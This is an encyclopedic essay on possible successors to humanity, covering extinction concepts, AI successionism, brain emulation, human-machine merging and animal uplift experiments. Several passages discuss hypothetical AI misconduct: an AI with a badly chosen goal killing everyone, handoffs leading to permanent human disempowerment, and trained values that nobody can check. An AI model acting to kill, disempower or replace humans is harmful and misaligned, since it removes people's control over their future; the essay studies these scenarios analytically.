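# Successors to Humanity: Posthuman Intelligence and the Critique of Humanity as the Subject of Risk

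## What a successor to humanity would be

In philosophy and futures studies, a successor to humanity is an intelligent agent or population of agents, either nonhuman or no longer human, that takes over the leading role humans now have. The usual candidates are artificial intelligence, copies of human minds running on computers, animals engineered to have roughly human intelligence, and species that might evolve after people are gone. The roboticist Hans Moravec presented one of the best-known versions of the idea in *Mind Children* (1988), where he foresaw a world of "self-improving, thinking machines" and cheerfully concluded that the human race was in its last century.

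Some people who work on AI now treat the replacement of humanity by AI more as a goal than as a forecast. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article of May 2026, describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025, where most attendees thought of AI as humanity's rightful heir. Others find the prospect appalling. They disagree partly about values, but a fair amount of the disagreement comes from people using "human", "extinct" and "successor" in different senses.

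### Intelligence, hosts and posthumans

Intelligence here means the capacity to achieve ends. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) found that the many existing definitions commonly treat intelligence as a property of an agent interacting with its surroundings, relate it to success at some goal, and make it depend on how well the agent adapts when goals and surroundings change. They combined these features in their own definition, which says that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this definition among the closest things researchers have to a consensus. The definition applies to non-human agents as well as to people.

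The definition of intelligence leaves out consciousness, kindness and good judgement about which goals to have. A machine with no inner life that converted the planet into paperclips with enormous skill would count as highly intelligent. So to show that a successor would be valuable, one has to show more than its intelligence, for instance that it feels or that its life goes well.

A host is the physical thing that carries an intelligence, such as a human brain, a computer or an altered animal. Many people suspect that one kind of intelligence could have several kinds of host. One of the definitions collected in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) describes intelligence as "the computational part" of the ability to achieve goals. If that is right, things other than brains might be able to do the computing.

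Authors use "posthuman" in quite different senses. Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general capacity that greatly exceeds anything a current human could reach without new technology. It lists three such capacities: healthspan (staying healthy, active and productive), cognition, and emotion (enjoying life and responding fittingly to events and other people). A woman who was as fit at 170 as she had been at 30 would qualify even if her mind were ordinary. In what follows, a posthuman must also be descended from humans or made by them, which excludes aliens.

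Some posthumans would not be successors, and some successors would not be posthuman. The woman of 170, for example, may live quietly among her neighbours and lead nobody, in which case she succeeds no one. A species that evolved long after humans had vanished could run the planet without being posthuman, since no human would have made it or been its ancestor. The word "successor" implies no approval, but "worthy successor", a phrase popularised by the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, does. As quoted by the philosopher and historian Émile P. Torres (2025) in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Faggella means a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that you would gladly have it, and not humanity, control the government and decide the future of life.

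### Who dies, what remains and who decides

Discussions of the end of humanity often conflate three independent questions: whether the biological species *Homo sapiens* dies out, whether anything with intelligence comparable to that of present-day people remains, and who makes the decisions that determine how the future goes.

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that an engineered pathogen that killed every human being would probably spare distantly related animals, because genetic distance makes it hard for pathogens to cross between species. The surviving animals would not reason as people do, and none would be in charge. Mogensen also raises the possibility that another species could later master technology. Earth would then have a species in charge again, but humans would still be extinct.

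The species could also die out while intelligence continues. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) describes a scenario in which people edit their own genes, a new posthuman species appears within a generation or two, and the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* gradually disappear. Torres also gives a variant in which computer scientists build a population of intelligent machines and the human population then dwindles to nothing. In a worse variant, an AI with a badly chosen goal kills everyone and goes on to make paperclips. The three questions have the same answers in all three cases: the species is gone, intelligence remains, and the newcomers direct the future. These outcomes aren't equally good, so the questions describe an outcome without evaluating it.

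Humans can also survive the loss of human intelligence. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns imagines a "Stupid Virus" that spreads across the world and takes away people's ability to reason. People would go on eating and reproducing, but they would have no complex language, art or science, and no one would be directing the species' future.

The most confusing cases are those in which humans and intelligence both survive, but humans no longer make the decisions. In one version, what the AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls "legacy humans" live on in a world that posthumans run. Another is a handoff, in which people deliberately give AI the most important decisions and go on with their lives. The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, recommends doing this with most high-stakes decisions once the AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. Whether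 a handoff is a disaster depends a good deal on whether people can reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reserve the term "permanent human disempowerment" for cases where humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way of getting it back. Delegation alone doesn't meet this definition, but they note that people who were safe and rich could still be disempowered in this sense.

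Finally, humans might survive and keep making the decisions. Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, told the New York symposium that "there is an option out there where AI is just a tool for us". In that world, non-human intelligence may be abundant without becoming humanity's successor.

Copied minds fit this scheme less neatly. Mogensen describes a future with no human organisms but many billions of emulations, which are minds derived from scans of human beings and run on computer hardware. Each has a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. *Homo sapiens* as biologists understand it would be gone. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) leaves aside the debate over whether humanity would be gone too, and Mogensen thinks the answer depends on why one cared about human survival.

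### Terminal and final extinction

Torres names two of the outcomes above. Terminal extinction occurs when *Homo sapiens* dies out entirely and forever. Final extinction is terminal extinction that leaves no successor. If the pathogen kills everyone and nothing follows, the extinction is both terminal and final, but if gene-edited posthumans replace us, it is only terminal. It is less clear whether extinction is final if a new species takes over millions of years later, since humans would have left nobody behind but somebody would have come after them.

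The paperclip story is also a problem for Torres's definition of a successor as "anything that succeeds or comes after us". The murderous AI counts as a successor, so humanity avoids final extinction even though the AI kills everyone. To deal with this, Torres adds a further category, normative extinction, in which humans have successors but the successors lack something they ought to have. The standard example is consciousness. Machines could do science, write poetry and hang out in bars just as people do, without experiencing anything. Someone who thinks that all value requires experience will regard a world with only those machines as no better than an empty one.

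In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres uses these distinctions to charge that many technologists who warn of "human extinction" mean only the final kind and let the public assume they mean the terminal kind. This may not describe everyone Torres has in mind, but the vocabulary is still helpful because "I oppose human extinction" is ambiguous without it. Neither term applies to a handoff or to a world of legacy humans, because both terms concern who exists rather than who decides, and in these cases humans have not gone extinct.

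### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

To clarify what might be bad about extinction, Torres also distinguishes Going Extinct, the process or event through which the species disappears, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. The difference resembles that between dying and being dead. A person can fear a painful death without being troubled by the thought of no longer existing, or can fear both. Almost everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be terrible if it involved mass suffering and billions of early deaths. People disagree about Being Extinct, and Torres sorts their views into three positions.

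On an *equivalence view*, the badness of extinction is exactly the badness of Going Extinct. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be the worst possible catastrophe because it had the most victims, and the fact that it ended humanity would not make it any worse. Extinction would not be bad if people died out painlessly and by choice. Torres holds a view of this kind, with some qualifications.

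A *further-loss view* holds that Being Extinct is bad as well, because of what it prevents. Derek Parfit's classic argument compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second rules out every future generation. Further-loss theorists disagree about what is lost. Some point to the happy lives that nobody will live, while others point to science, art and moral progress, or to projects that earlier generations began and trusted later ones to finish.

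On a *pro-extinctionist view*, Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Most people who hold this view condemn any violent or involuntary route to extinction, though a few fringe groups have taken it to justify murder. The philosopher David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, wants people only to stop having children.

If a catastrophe killed more and more people over a week, nearly everyone would think it got worse as the number of dead rose. At the last death, an equivalence theorist thinks the badness stops rising, a further-loss theorist like Parfit thinks it rises sharply, and a pro-extinctionist thinks it starts to fall.

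### A test case

Suppose everyone alive decides, without pressure or deception, not to have children. The last generation grows old in comfort, and conscious, flourishing artificial beings inherit the Earth. This would be terminal extinction without final extinction, and it would involve no violence that could cloud our judgement of the case.

An equivalence theorist should find nothing bad in this scenario, provided the last people really are content. But several philosophers, including Samuel Scheffler, have argued that knowing no one will come after you could take away much of the point of your own life, and any such despair counts as a harm of Going Extinct. The artificial beings affect the verdict only insofar as they comfort the people who are dying out, and apart from that comfort, the verdict would be the same if humanity left the planet to the birds.

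The artificial beings make a great difference to how the further-loss theorist judges extinction. If extinction is bad because happy lives are lost, the artificial beings supply happy lives, perhaps more and better ones. If it is bad because science and art are lost, they can presumably carry those on. The loss remains only for someone who thinks it matters that *humans* do these things. Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so on her account humanity ends when machines replace people, whatever the machines can do. A further-loss theorist who adopted her definition would count the test case as a true loss.

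Pro-extinctionists would disagree about replacing humanity with machines. Those who want to end all suffering would object because the new beings might suffer too; they need final extinction, which leaves no successors. Environmentalists who favor extinction would judge the change by how the machines would treat the biosphere. Others would welcome it. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres quotes, has argued that we should "engineer our extinction" so that the planet's resources can support artificial creatures with better lives.

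This last group fits poorly into Torres's scheme. By Torres's own account, they think final extinction would be a tragedy, for much the same reasons that Parfit gave. They are further-loss theorists about intelligent life in general who have become pro-extinctionists about *Homo sapiens*. This helps explain why some people whom Torres calls pro-extinctionist indignantly reject the label, since they spend their time trying to prevent what they call extinction.

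### Replacement and coexistence

On the replacement view, a better successor should take humanity's place, even if humans die out. On the coexistence view, posthumans or AIs may arise, but humans should continue beside them. AI successionism is the replacement view with AI as the successor. Torres describes an intermediate position, "extinction neutralism", whose adherents don't much mind whether humans persist once posthumans have arrived. Torres doubts that it would differ from pro-extinctionism in practice.

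People who agree on every definition above still disagree about whether succession would be good. A second dispute is whether "humanity" is the right subject for accounts of risk at all. Mogensen observes that this question hardly arises over short periods, since in the near future the end of humanity, on almost any reading, would coincide with the end of *Homo sapiens*. That is reassuring only if successors are a long way off, which AI successionists deny. Finneron-Burns raises a difficulty that doesn't depend on when successors arrive. If "humanity" means something over and above the people who make it up, its good can conflict with theirs. People living now might have to accept worse lives so that humanity lasts longer, and she is not sure that humanity's value outweighs their suffering.

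## Machines, copied minds and altered animals as possible hosts

How far off a successor is depends mostly on the host. AI already exists and does valuable work, nobody has yet copied the whole mind of even a worm, and the cleverest engineered monkeys are still monkeys. The hosts also differ in what they would take from us. A copied brain might carry one particular woman's memory of her wedding day, whereas an uplifted chimpanzee would carry no human memories at all. Anyone who wants a successor to be an heir, with some real tie to the people who came before, should care about this at least as much as about raw ability. (A species that evolved unaided after humans were gone would inherit little except our ruins.)

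### Machines trained on human text

Engineers make a modern AI system by training a large network of adjustable numbers, not by writing it line by line. They first train it to predict text, most of it by human authors, and then reward the answers and actions that human or automatic graders score highly. By late 2026 the strongest systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. If a successor needed only ability, AI would be the leading candidate by a wide margin.

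AI is not biologically descended from humans, and the only human memories it has are those people wrote down. A common reply is that humanity would live on in the training data. The Tufts biologist Michael Levin offers a friendly version of this idea in *The Space Of Possible Minds*, where he calls large language models chimeras because they learn from human creative work to imitate people. He also likens AIs to children, who babble, copy adults and talk confidently about things they have never experienced.

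If everyone died and the libraries survived, the books would still hold much of what the machines learned from, but few people would say that humanity had lived on in them. So preserving the data can't be enough for humanity to survive, and whatever a running AI adds must come from what it does with the data.

Knowing about values is different from having them. A historian can predict what a Spartan would say about cowardice without wanting to live like one, and a machine that had read all of Shakespeare could still turn the planet into paperclips. A model trained on our writing has learned from both Kant and the pamphlets of murderous movements. Later training largely determines which of these patterns govern its conduct, but that training rewards high scores, which are only a rough proxy for decency.

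The comparison with children helps less than it seems to. Parents who worry about a child's values can rely on much that they never taught, because the child has a human body, human fears and a human need for company. Levin doesn't claim that current AI architectures have anything like a human mind. So humanity would live on in AI in a thin cultural sense, since our languages, proofs and jokes might stay in use. Our values would live on only if training had put them there, and nobody can yet reliably check whether it has.

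### Copied brains

In whole-brain emulation, a team would preserve a person's brain, slice it, and image the slices finely enough to see the connections between neurons. Software would trace the cells from slice to slice to map the wiring. A computer would then run a simulation in which each model neuron affected its neighbours as the original had. If memory and character depend on that structure, the emulation would have the person's memories, habits and affections, and so would inherit more than any other host could.

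The mapping has gone well. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The team had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons in that tissue while the mouse watched videos. They cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, and imaging it produced 1.6 petabytes of data. A human brain has more than a million times the volume, so the same method would produce around two million petabytes.

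Simulation is further behind. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly map into a working model in which every neuron followed the same simple rule and only the connections differed. When they switched on its sugar-sensing neurons, even this crude model correctly predicted which other neurons a real fly needs to start feeding. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a version of the model to a simulated fly body. The map covers only the fly's brain, not the nerve cord that drives its legs, so the engineers had to supply that link themselves.

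In November 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese partners announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the Fugaku supercomputer. They built it from data pooled across many animals, so it models mouse cortex in general and contains no individual mouse's memories.

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows why a wiring map may not be enough to copy a mind. Biologists have had a map of its 302 neurons since 1986 and still can't reproduce the worm's full behaviour from it. Such a map shows which neurons connect, but gives much weaker evidence about how strong each connection is, how the surrounding chemistry changes a cell's response, or how connections change with learning. Simulating a fly's feeding reflex apparently doesn't require most of that detail, but reproducing a person's memory of her grandmother probably does.

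An old puzzle is whether the copy would be the same person as the original. Slicing the brain destroys the original, while a scan that left it intact would result in two people with a claim to the same life. This matters greatly to the person being copied but less to the question of succession, because even if every original died, the emulations would still remember human childhoods and love the people the originals had loved.

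### Merging with machines

Some technologists hope to become humanity's successor rather than be replaced by it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade into a side branch of evolution, or work out how to merge with it. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, a hostile article from 2026, collects his remarks. Altman has suggested that the merge might start with people becoming close friends with a chatbot. He told The New Yorker in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" is uploading our brains to the cloud, which he said he would love. He has signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains for that purpose. In 2025 he still wrote that the merge happens slowly, though in May 2026 he said that OpenAI wanted to build tools that elevate people and not entities that replace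 them.

Elon Musk has focused more on hardware. He co-founded Neuralink in 2016 to build brain implants. He has argued that phones already make us cyborgs of a sort, limited by how slowly we type and talk, and that a fast enough connection might let people keep up with AI. In January 2024 Neuralink put its first implant into a human patient, a paralysed man who then used it to move a computer cursor by thought. The implant helps him, but it is still far from letting a person share a mind with a machine.

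"Merging" with machines can mean anything from having a chatbot as a best friend, which leaves a person wholly human, to uploading one's brain, which makes that person an emulation and faces all the obstacles that emulation does. Moravec's *Mind Children* describes the truly gradual version, in which a robot surgeon simulates a conscious patient's brain a little at a time, checks that each simulated piece behaves like the original, and then removes the tissue. The patient never notices a break. Many people find this more reassuring than scanning a corpse, although the end product would be the same.

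The main problem is that the brain and its AI partner wouldn't improve at the same rate. Even if the implant worked perfectly, the brain would stay at its old speed while the AI got better every few months, so the AI would make a growing share of the pair's good decisions. Musk predicts, in a forecast quoted by The Nation, that biological intelligence will soon make up less than 1 percent of all the intelligence on Earth. A merged being with the same proportions would be an AI whose human part contributed little. The person could avoid this by replacing her brain tissue too, but then she would be back to emulation.

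The Nation raises the more practical objection that whoever owned the computers would decide who got to merge with them. It also separates technologies that improve human life as it is, like pacemakers and cochlear implants, from those that would turn us into something else. Some technologies are harder to classify, such as an implant that restores a stroke patient's memory and then keeps improving it.

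### The case for uplifting animals

Uplift means raising a nonhuman animal to roughly human intelligence by genetic or other engineering. The futurist George Dvorsky argues that we will have a duty to do this once we can. His main argument draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or temperament. Rawls thought they would cautiously choose rules that make the worst position as good as possible, a strategy known as maximin.

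Dvorsky's *All Together Now* extends Rawls's veil of ignorance to hide your species as well. You might turn out to be an ape, an elephant or a dolphin in an advanced human civilisation, which Dvorsky considers the worst outcome. Rawls also held that justice governs the distribution of "primary goods", which people need whatever else they want. Dvorsky thinks uplift technology would become a primary good, since an ape would need it to take part in society at all. People behind the veil would therefore insist on uplift in case they turned out to be apes, and refusing it to animals that had lost the "species lottery" would be unjust.

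He has other arguments that don't depend on Rawls. He thinks it would be hypocritical for humans to enhance themselves and leave the other sapient animals behind. He also fears that if nobody regulates the technology, engineers could make "happy slaves", his term for animals clever enough for dangerous or degrading work but unable to mind it. To prevent this, he proposes granting legal personhood to the animals that qualify for it and outlawing any change that deliberately limits an animal's mind.

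Uplift alone would not produce a successor. Dvorsky wants uplifted animals to be equal partners with humans, which is a coexistence view, and an ape with roughly human intelligence would take over only if humans stepped aside or died out. He expects both humans and uplifted animals to eventually leave their bodies for computers, where their biological origins would hardly matter. Uplift would then be a way to bring more species to emulation.

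The evidence he could cite was mostly about culture. In 2005 the Great Ape Trust in Iowa moved eight bonobos into an 18-room house with a kitchen, musical instruments and a camera at the front door so they could decide whom to let in. The bonobos communicated through touch screens with more than 250 symbols, and one 25-year-old could answer questions at about the level of a three-year-old child. The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf doubted they would get much further, because they showed no grasp of syntax or of past and future and did not actively teach one another. If Suddendorf is right, better surroundings won't be enough, and someone would have to change the animals' brains.

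### Mice and monkeys with human genes

The first well-known attempts used mice. People with a damaged copy of the gene *FOXP2* have trouble speaking. The human protein differs from the chimpanzee's in two of its building blocks, and researchers made the same two changes in mice. The review *FOXP2* reports that, across almost 300 measurements of the animals' bodies and behaviour, the effects were mainly in the brain. The mice had less dopamine, longer branches on certain neurons and slightly different ultrasonic calls.

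Schreiweis, Bornschein and colleagues (2014), in *Humanized Foxp2 accelerates learning by enhancing transitions from declarative to procedural performance*, then tested how such mice learn. To reach food in a maze, a mouse had to turn left or right at a T-junction depending on the texture of the floor. This takes declarative memory (memory for events and places) at first and becomes a habit with practice. The mice with the human form of the gene learned faster. To find out why, the team used a second maze that could test each kind of memory separately. According to the McGovern Institute's *Neuroscientists identify key role of language gene* (2014), the altered mice did better than ordinary ones only when a task required the two kinds of memory to interact. So the change seems to have sped up the shift from deliberate performance to habit, which might well help an infant learning to talk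 but isn't a general boost to intelligence.

Monkeys are a more serious test, because their brains are much closer to ours. The gene *MCPH1* affects brain growth, and babies with damaged copies are born with very small heads. In *Transgenic rhesus monkeys carrying the human MCPH1 gene copies show human-like neoteny* (2019), Shi, Luo and colleagues used a virus to insert two to nine copies of the human gene into rhesus monkey embryos. They produced 11 modified animals over two generations. Five survived, and the team scanned their brains repeatedly and compared them with the brains of six ordinary monkeys.

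The modified monkeys' brains matured more slowly but did not end up larger. The grey matter of the cortex reached its peak volume 164 days later on average. Human brains also develop unusually slowly, and Shi and colleagues suggest that the delay gave experience more time to shape the monkeys' brains. In the memory test, a monkey saw a coloured shape on a screen, waited for up to 32 seconds, and then had to pick out the same shape. The modified monkeys were right more often after every length of wait, and they answered faster.

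This is limited evidence, because the sample was only five animals, three of them twins. The modified monkeys were also delivered by caesarean about a week early, which the team thinks explains why they started out smaller. A week is short next to 164 days, so early birth probably doesn't account for the whole delay. A bigger problem is that the monkeys kept their own version of the gene and made far more of the human protein than of their own. As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't show whether the human version matters or whether extra protein of any kind would have had the same effect.

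The same laboratory then studied *SRGAP2C*, a gene that arose by duplication about 2.4 million years ago and that only humans carry. In *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, Meng, Lin and colleagues (2023) transferred embryos with the gene into 42 surrogate mothers. Eleven became pregnant, producing 15 modified cynomolgus macaques, eight of them live births. The team scanned the brains of four modified and four ordinary monkeys from the age of three months to three years. The modified monkeys' brains were smaller at first but were still growing when the scans ended, after the ordinary monkeys' brains had reached their peak size.

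At three to four years old, the modified monkeys were slower than the others at picking food out of small holes, but at seven to eight they were faster and succeeded more often. They also did better when food lay behind a transparent barrier, because they less often made the natural mistake of reaching straight for it. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if delayed development is useful, although a test at age three would have suggested that the gene did harm. With so few animals, one unusually deft monkey could shift the averages a good deal.

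Other researchers have enlarged a primate's cortex. *ARHGAP11B*, another gene found only in humans, makes certain brain stem cells multiply. Marmoset fetuses normally have smooth brains, but *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* describes fetuses with this gene whose cortex was larger and had begun to fold. The experiment stopped before birth, so nobody knows how such an animal would think. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* notes, however, that in a line of mice with the gene, the larger cortex lasted into adulthood and the animals' cognitive abilities improved.

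An implant can also improve a monkey's performance without changing its genes. In *Prefrontal cortical microcircuits bind perception to executive control*, researchers placed electrodes in the prefrontal cortex of four male rhesus monkeys and trained them to match images for juice. *Inter-laminar microcircuits across neocortex* explains how such a device works. Software first identifies the firing patterns that accompany correct answers. The device then reads activity in the upper layers of the cortex and, while the monkey is choosing, stimulates a deeper layer with the pattern associated with a correct answer. The stimulation improved the monkeys' performance. But the device only replays patterns that the animal's own brain produces when it answers correctly, so it is hard to see how it could produce a thought that the monkey could never have had.

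All of this is very far from uplift. *The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* estimates that humans have 16.3 billion cortical neurons, chimpanzees about 8 billion and macaques about 1.7 billion. Chimpanzees have nearly five times as many as macaques without any human-specific genes, so adding such genes to a macaque one at a time may address the wrong part of the difference between macaques and humans. A chimpanzee would be a better starting point, but nobody knows how many changes it would need. In *After many a summer dies the swan*, Wu (2019) asks how many gene replacements would turn a chimpanzee into something that could ride the subway without causing a panic. Genome sequencing has found more than 3 million single-letter differences in DNA, but Wu points out that we can't tell from the list which of them matter.

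### Consent, suffering and the Great Ape Test

An ape can't consent to uplift because nobody can explain uplift to it. Dvorsky compares apes to young children, for whom others have to decide, and then returns to the veil of ignorance. He argues that an ape imagined as a free and rational chooser would pick uplift, so we may presume its consent. This seems circular, because an ape that can weigh principles of justice has already been uplifted, at least in imagination, and we would expect it to approve.

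Dvorsky's second, more practical suggestion is to uplift a few individuals first and ask them how they like it. Their answers would be much better evidence than guesses. However, he concedes that an uplifted animal would be for all practical purposes a new person, even if it remembered its old life much as an adult remembers childhood. The new person might be glad to exist, but that wouldn't show that the old ape would have wanted to be replaced. The genetic experiments raise a different difficulty because they alter embryos. No earlier ape exists who could consent, remember or lose anything, so the decision looks more like choosing what kind of creature to bring into the world.

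Dvorsky's historical precedents don't help much either. He treats the European colonisation of the Americas as a traumatic case of cultural uplift, and contrasts it with a group of nearly 80 Nukak people who walked out of the Colombian jungle in 2006 and asked to join the wider society. Uplifted animals would not have asked, so their position is closer to that of the people whom the colonists decided to improve.

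The harm to the animals is easier to document. Of the eight first-generation *MCPH1* monkeys, two died in a premature abortion and one died of unknown causes at 76 days old. The team killed the three second-generation monkeys as fetuses to study their brains. Shi and colleagues also killed unmodified monkeys for comparison. In MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists have put human brain genes in monkeys*, Martin Styner, a co-author who had helped with the brain scans, said he had considered taking his name off the paper and saw no good reason for more work of this kind. The geneticist James Sikela called such work a classic slippery slope. Bing Su, who led the research, replied that monkeys and humans diverged 25 million years ago and that a few human genes could not turn a monkey into anything else.

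Su's reply may well be correct about his own monkeys, but it doesn't help someone who wants uplift to succeed. The bioethicist Jacqueline Glover raised the right question about successful uplift when she asked MIT Technology Review, "Where would they live and what would they do?" Arnason, in *The Moral Status of Cognitively Enhanced Monkeys and Other Novel Beings*, worries that such animals could be outcasts among both humans and their own kind, and might suffer more because they understood their position. Dvorsky's answer is legal personhood and a welcoming society, but even with legal personhood, the first uplifted chimpanzee would have nobody like itself to talk to.

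These harms are also a problem for the argument from Rawls. Someone behind the veil might turn out to be an ordinary chimpanzee or one of the animals in the trials. A cautious chooser who follows maximin compares the worst position under each policy. Under uplift, that may well be the position of an animal in a failed early trial, who would be worse off than a chimpanzee left alone in a protected forest. So maximin could easily rule out the programme that Dvorsky uses it to justify. He would need to show that the research could go ahead without such victims, or that apes left alone would be even worse off.

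The Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu told BBC Science Focus, in *Monkeys with human brain genes*, that making an animal cleverer is not unethical in itself, and that what matters is how people treat the animal. Arnason similarly holds that making a monkey's brain more human-like raises no problem of moral status unless the monkey becomes self-conscious in the way that makes someone a person. Both views are fairly permissive about today's experiments, but uplift aims to create the kind of self-consciousness that Arnason thinks would raise a problem.

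Another objection to uplift is that it judges animals by a human standard. Dvorsky invites this objection when he says that we can regard great apes as "disabled humans". He answers that the goal is better functioning, not resemblance to us, so his view is "intellicentric" rather than human-centred. He also points out that supporters of uplift want humans to outgrow their limits too.

This reply is fair as far as it goes, but we mostly measure ape intelligence by comparing apes with children. The psychologists David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins, whose article New Hampshire Public Radio covered, argue that every direct comparison that found humans superior had failed to match the apes and children on factors such as testing environment. Dvorsky's own example of the bonobos with a kitchen and a touch screen suggests that surroundings matter a great deal. Better tests might narrow the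 gap, but no plausible change to a test would enable a chimpanzee to do algebra. The deeper question is whether a chimpanzee is worse off for being unable to do it. Calling a view "intellicentric" names the assumption that it is, but doesn't show that the assumption is wrong.

Regulators have mostly tried to stop experiments well short of this point. The UK's Academy of Medical Sciences discussed a "Great Ape Test" in its 2011 report *Animals Containing Human Material*. Under this test, researchers should stop if a monkey with human genes or cells begins to show abilities like those of a chimpanzee, because the UK does not allow experiments on great apes and the monkey would have a similar claim to protection. The Academy's *Government adopts Academy recommendations* (2016) records that the Home Office accepted the 2011 report's three categories of experiment. Most experiments go through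 the normal process, contentious ones need review by a national expert body, and a narrow range should not be licensed.

The test is sensible, but it can be applied only after someone has created the animal. It also depends on the comparisons between species that Leavens and his colleagues distrust. A rule that stops research at chimpanzee-level ability rules out uplift altogether, because that level is a stage on the way to human-level ability.

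Rules elsewhere have a similar effect. *Comparison of the 2021 International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) guidelines* notes that researchers who put human stem cells into other primates must not use apes. In the United States, according to The Hastings Center, chimpanzees are protected from invasive research but macaques are not. Such rules let scientists work on animals that are far from having humanlike minds, but not on the ones that might come close.

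### Living tissue joined to machines

Levin thinks that sorting hosts into natural and artificial is already out of date, because people with insulin pumps or cochlear implants are modest hybrids. He predicts that within a decade or two humans will diverge into many kinds of hybrid, with new senses, altered cognition or direct connections to other minds, and will live among robots that may contain some human cells. Levin also favours coexistence. He calls his goal "synthbiosis", in which radically different beings learn to live together in ways that benefit them all. He wants us to look after a growing variety of minds and doesn't single out any of them as humanity's heir.

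His case rests more on biology than on computing. He argues that cells solve problems and store memories even outside the brain, and that engineers can steer them without controlling every step. A 24-hour treatment can start a frog regrowing a lost leg, and the growth continues for a year and a half without further treatment. A simple electrical pattern can make cells elsewhere in a frog's body build an eye. If tissue is this flexible, it might also adapt to living inside a machine.

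A little evidence suggests that living neurons can learn when connected to a chip. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 human and mouse neurons, growing on a chip that fed them electrical signals, had improved at the video game Pong. Their play was poor, and other scientists objected strongly when the company called the cells "sentient". Nobody has yet built a hybrid of living tissue and machine that reasons or plans. Living tissue needs feeding, dies easily and is hard to copy, so it isn't obvious why a future engineer would choose it over silicon.

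What a hybrid would inherit depends on how it is made. A woman with a memory implant keeps her childhood and her friends, while a robot with a few million human neurons has human DNA but no childhood or friends. Levin doesn't see change itself as a threat, because a species must change to survive and eventually becomes a different species if it changes enough. He compares the process to a caterpillar, which largely rebuilds its brain as it becomes a butterfly but keeps some of what it learned. But the butterfly is the same animal as the caterpillar, whereas a robot with human cells may have no human past to keep.

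| Host | What it would inherit from humans | Evidence so far | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI trained on human text | Much of our written culture; values only if training instils them | Working agents that finish day-long software tasks and help prove major theorems | Nobody can reliably check which values a system has |
| Copied brain | Memories, character and values of particular people | Complete fly brain map; one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex; crude fly simulations | Wiring maps leave out much of what a mind probably depends on |
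| Human merged with AI | Everything at first, less as the machine part grows | Implants that let paralysed people control a cursor | The machine part improves and the brain does not |
| Uplifted animal | A few human genes, and any culture we teach it | Small gains in memory and dexterity in a handful of monkeys | Unknown genetics, harm to the animals, and rules that protect apes |
| Hybrid of tissue and machine | Anything from a whole life to a few cells | Medical implants; neurons on a chip that play Pong badly | No hybrid built from cells can yet reason or plan |

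## Whom "humanity" names in definitions of existential risk

If everyone uploaded their minds and the last human body died, some people would say that humanity had survived and others that it had gone extinct. Definitions of existential risk don't settle the matter, because they differ. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* notes that in everyday use, an existential risk is a risk that *Homo sapiens* will disappear. Philosophers who study such risks mostly define the term more broadly, but not all in the same way.

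### Four definitions

Bostrom, in *Existential risks* (2002), applied the term "existential risk" to outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In the next sentence he wrote of danger to "humankind as a whole", as though the two phrases meant the same. In a 2013 paper, which Finneron-Burns quotes, he explicitly used "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, because he saw no reason to think that the biological concept of a species matches what we have reason to value. On this view, it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants could no longer interbreed with people like us.

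The 2013 definition covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for "desirable future development". An AI that killed all humans would be intelligent and come from Earth, so if it counts as life, such life would not have gone extinct. Bostrom can still call the outcome a catastrophe, but only because the AI's future would be undesirable.

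In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of "humanity's longterm potential". In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he explains that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons. If we "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents", he wants "humanity" to include them. He also thinks that reaching our full potential would probably transform us into something beyond the humanity of today. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* finds only one catch in this hopeful picture, the word "us".

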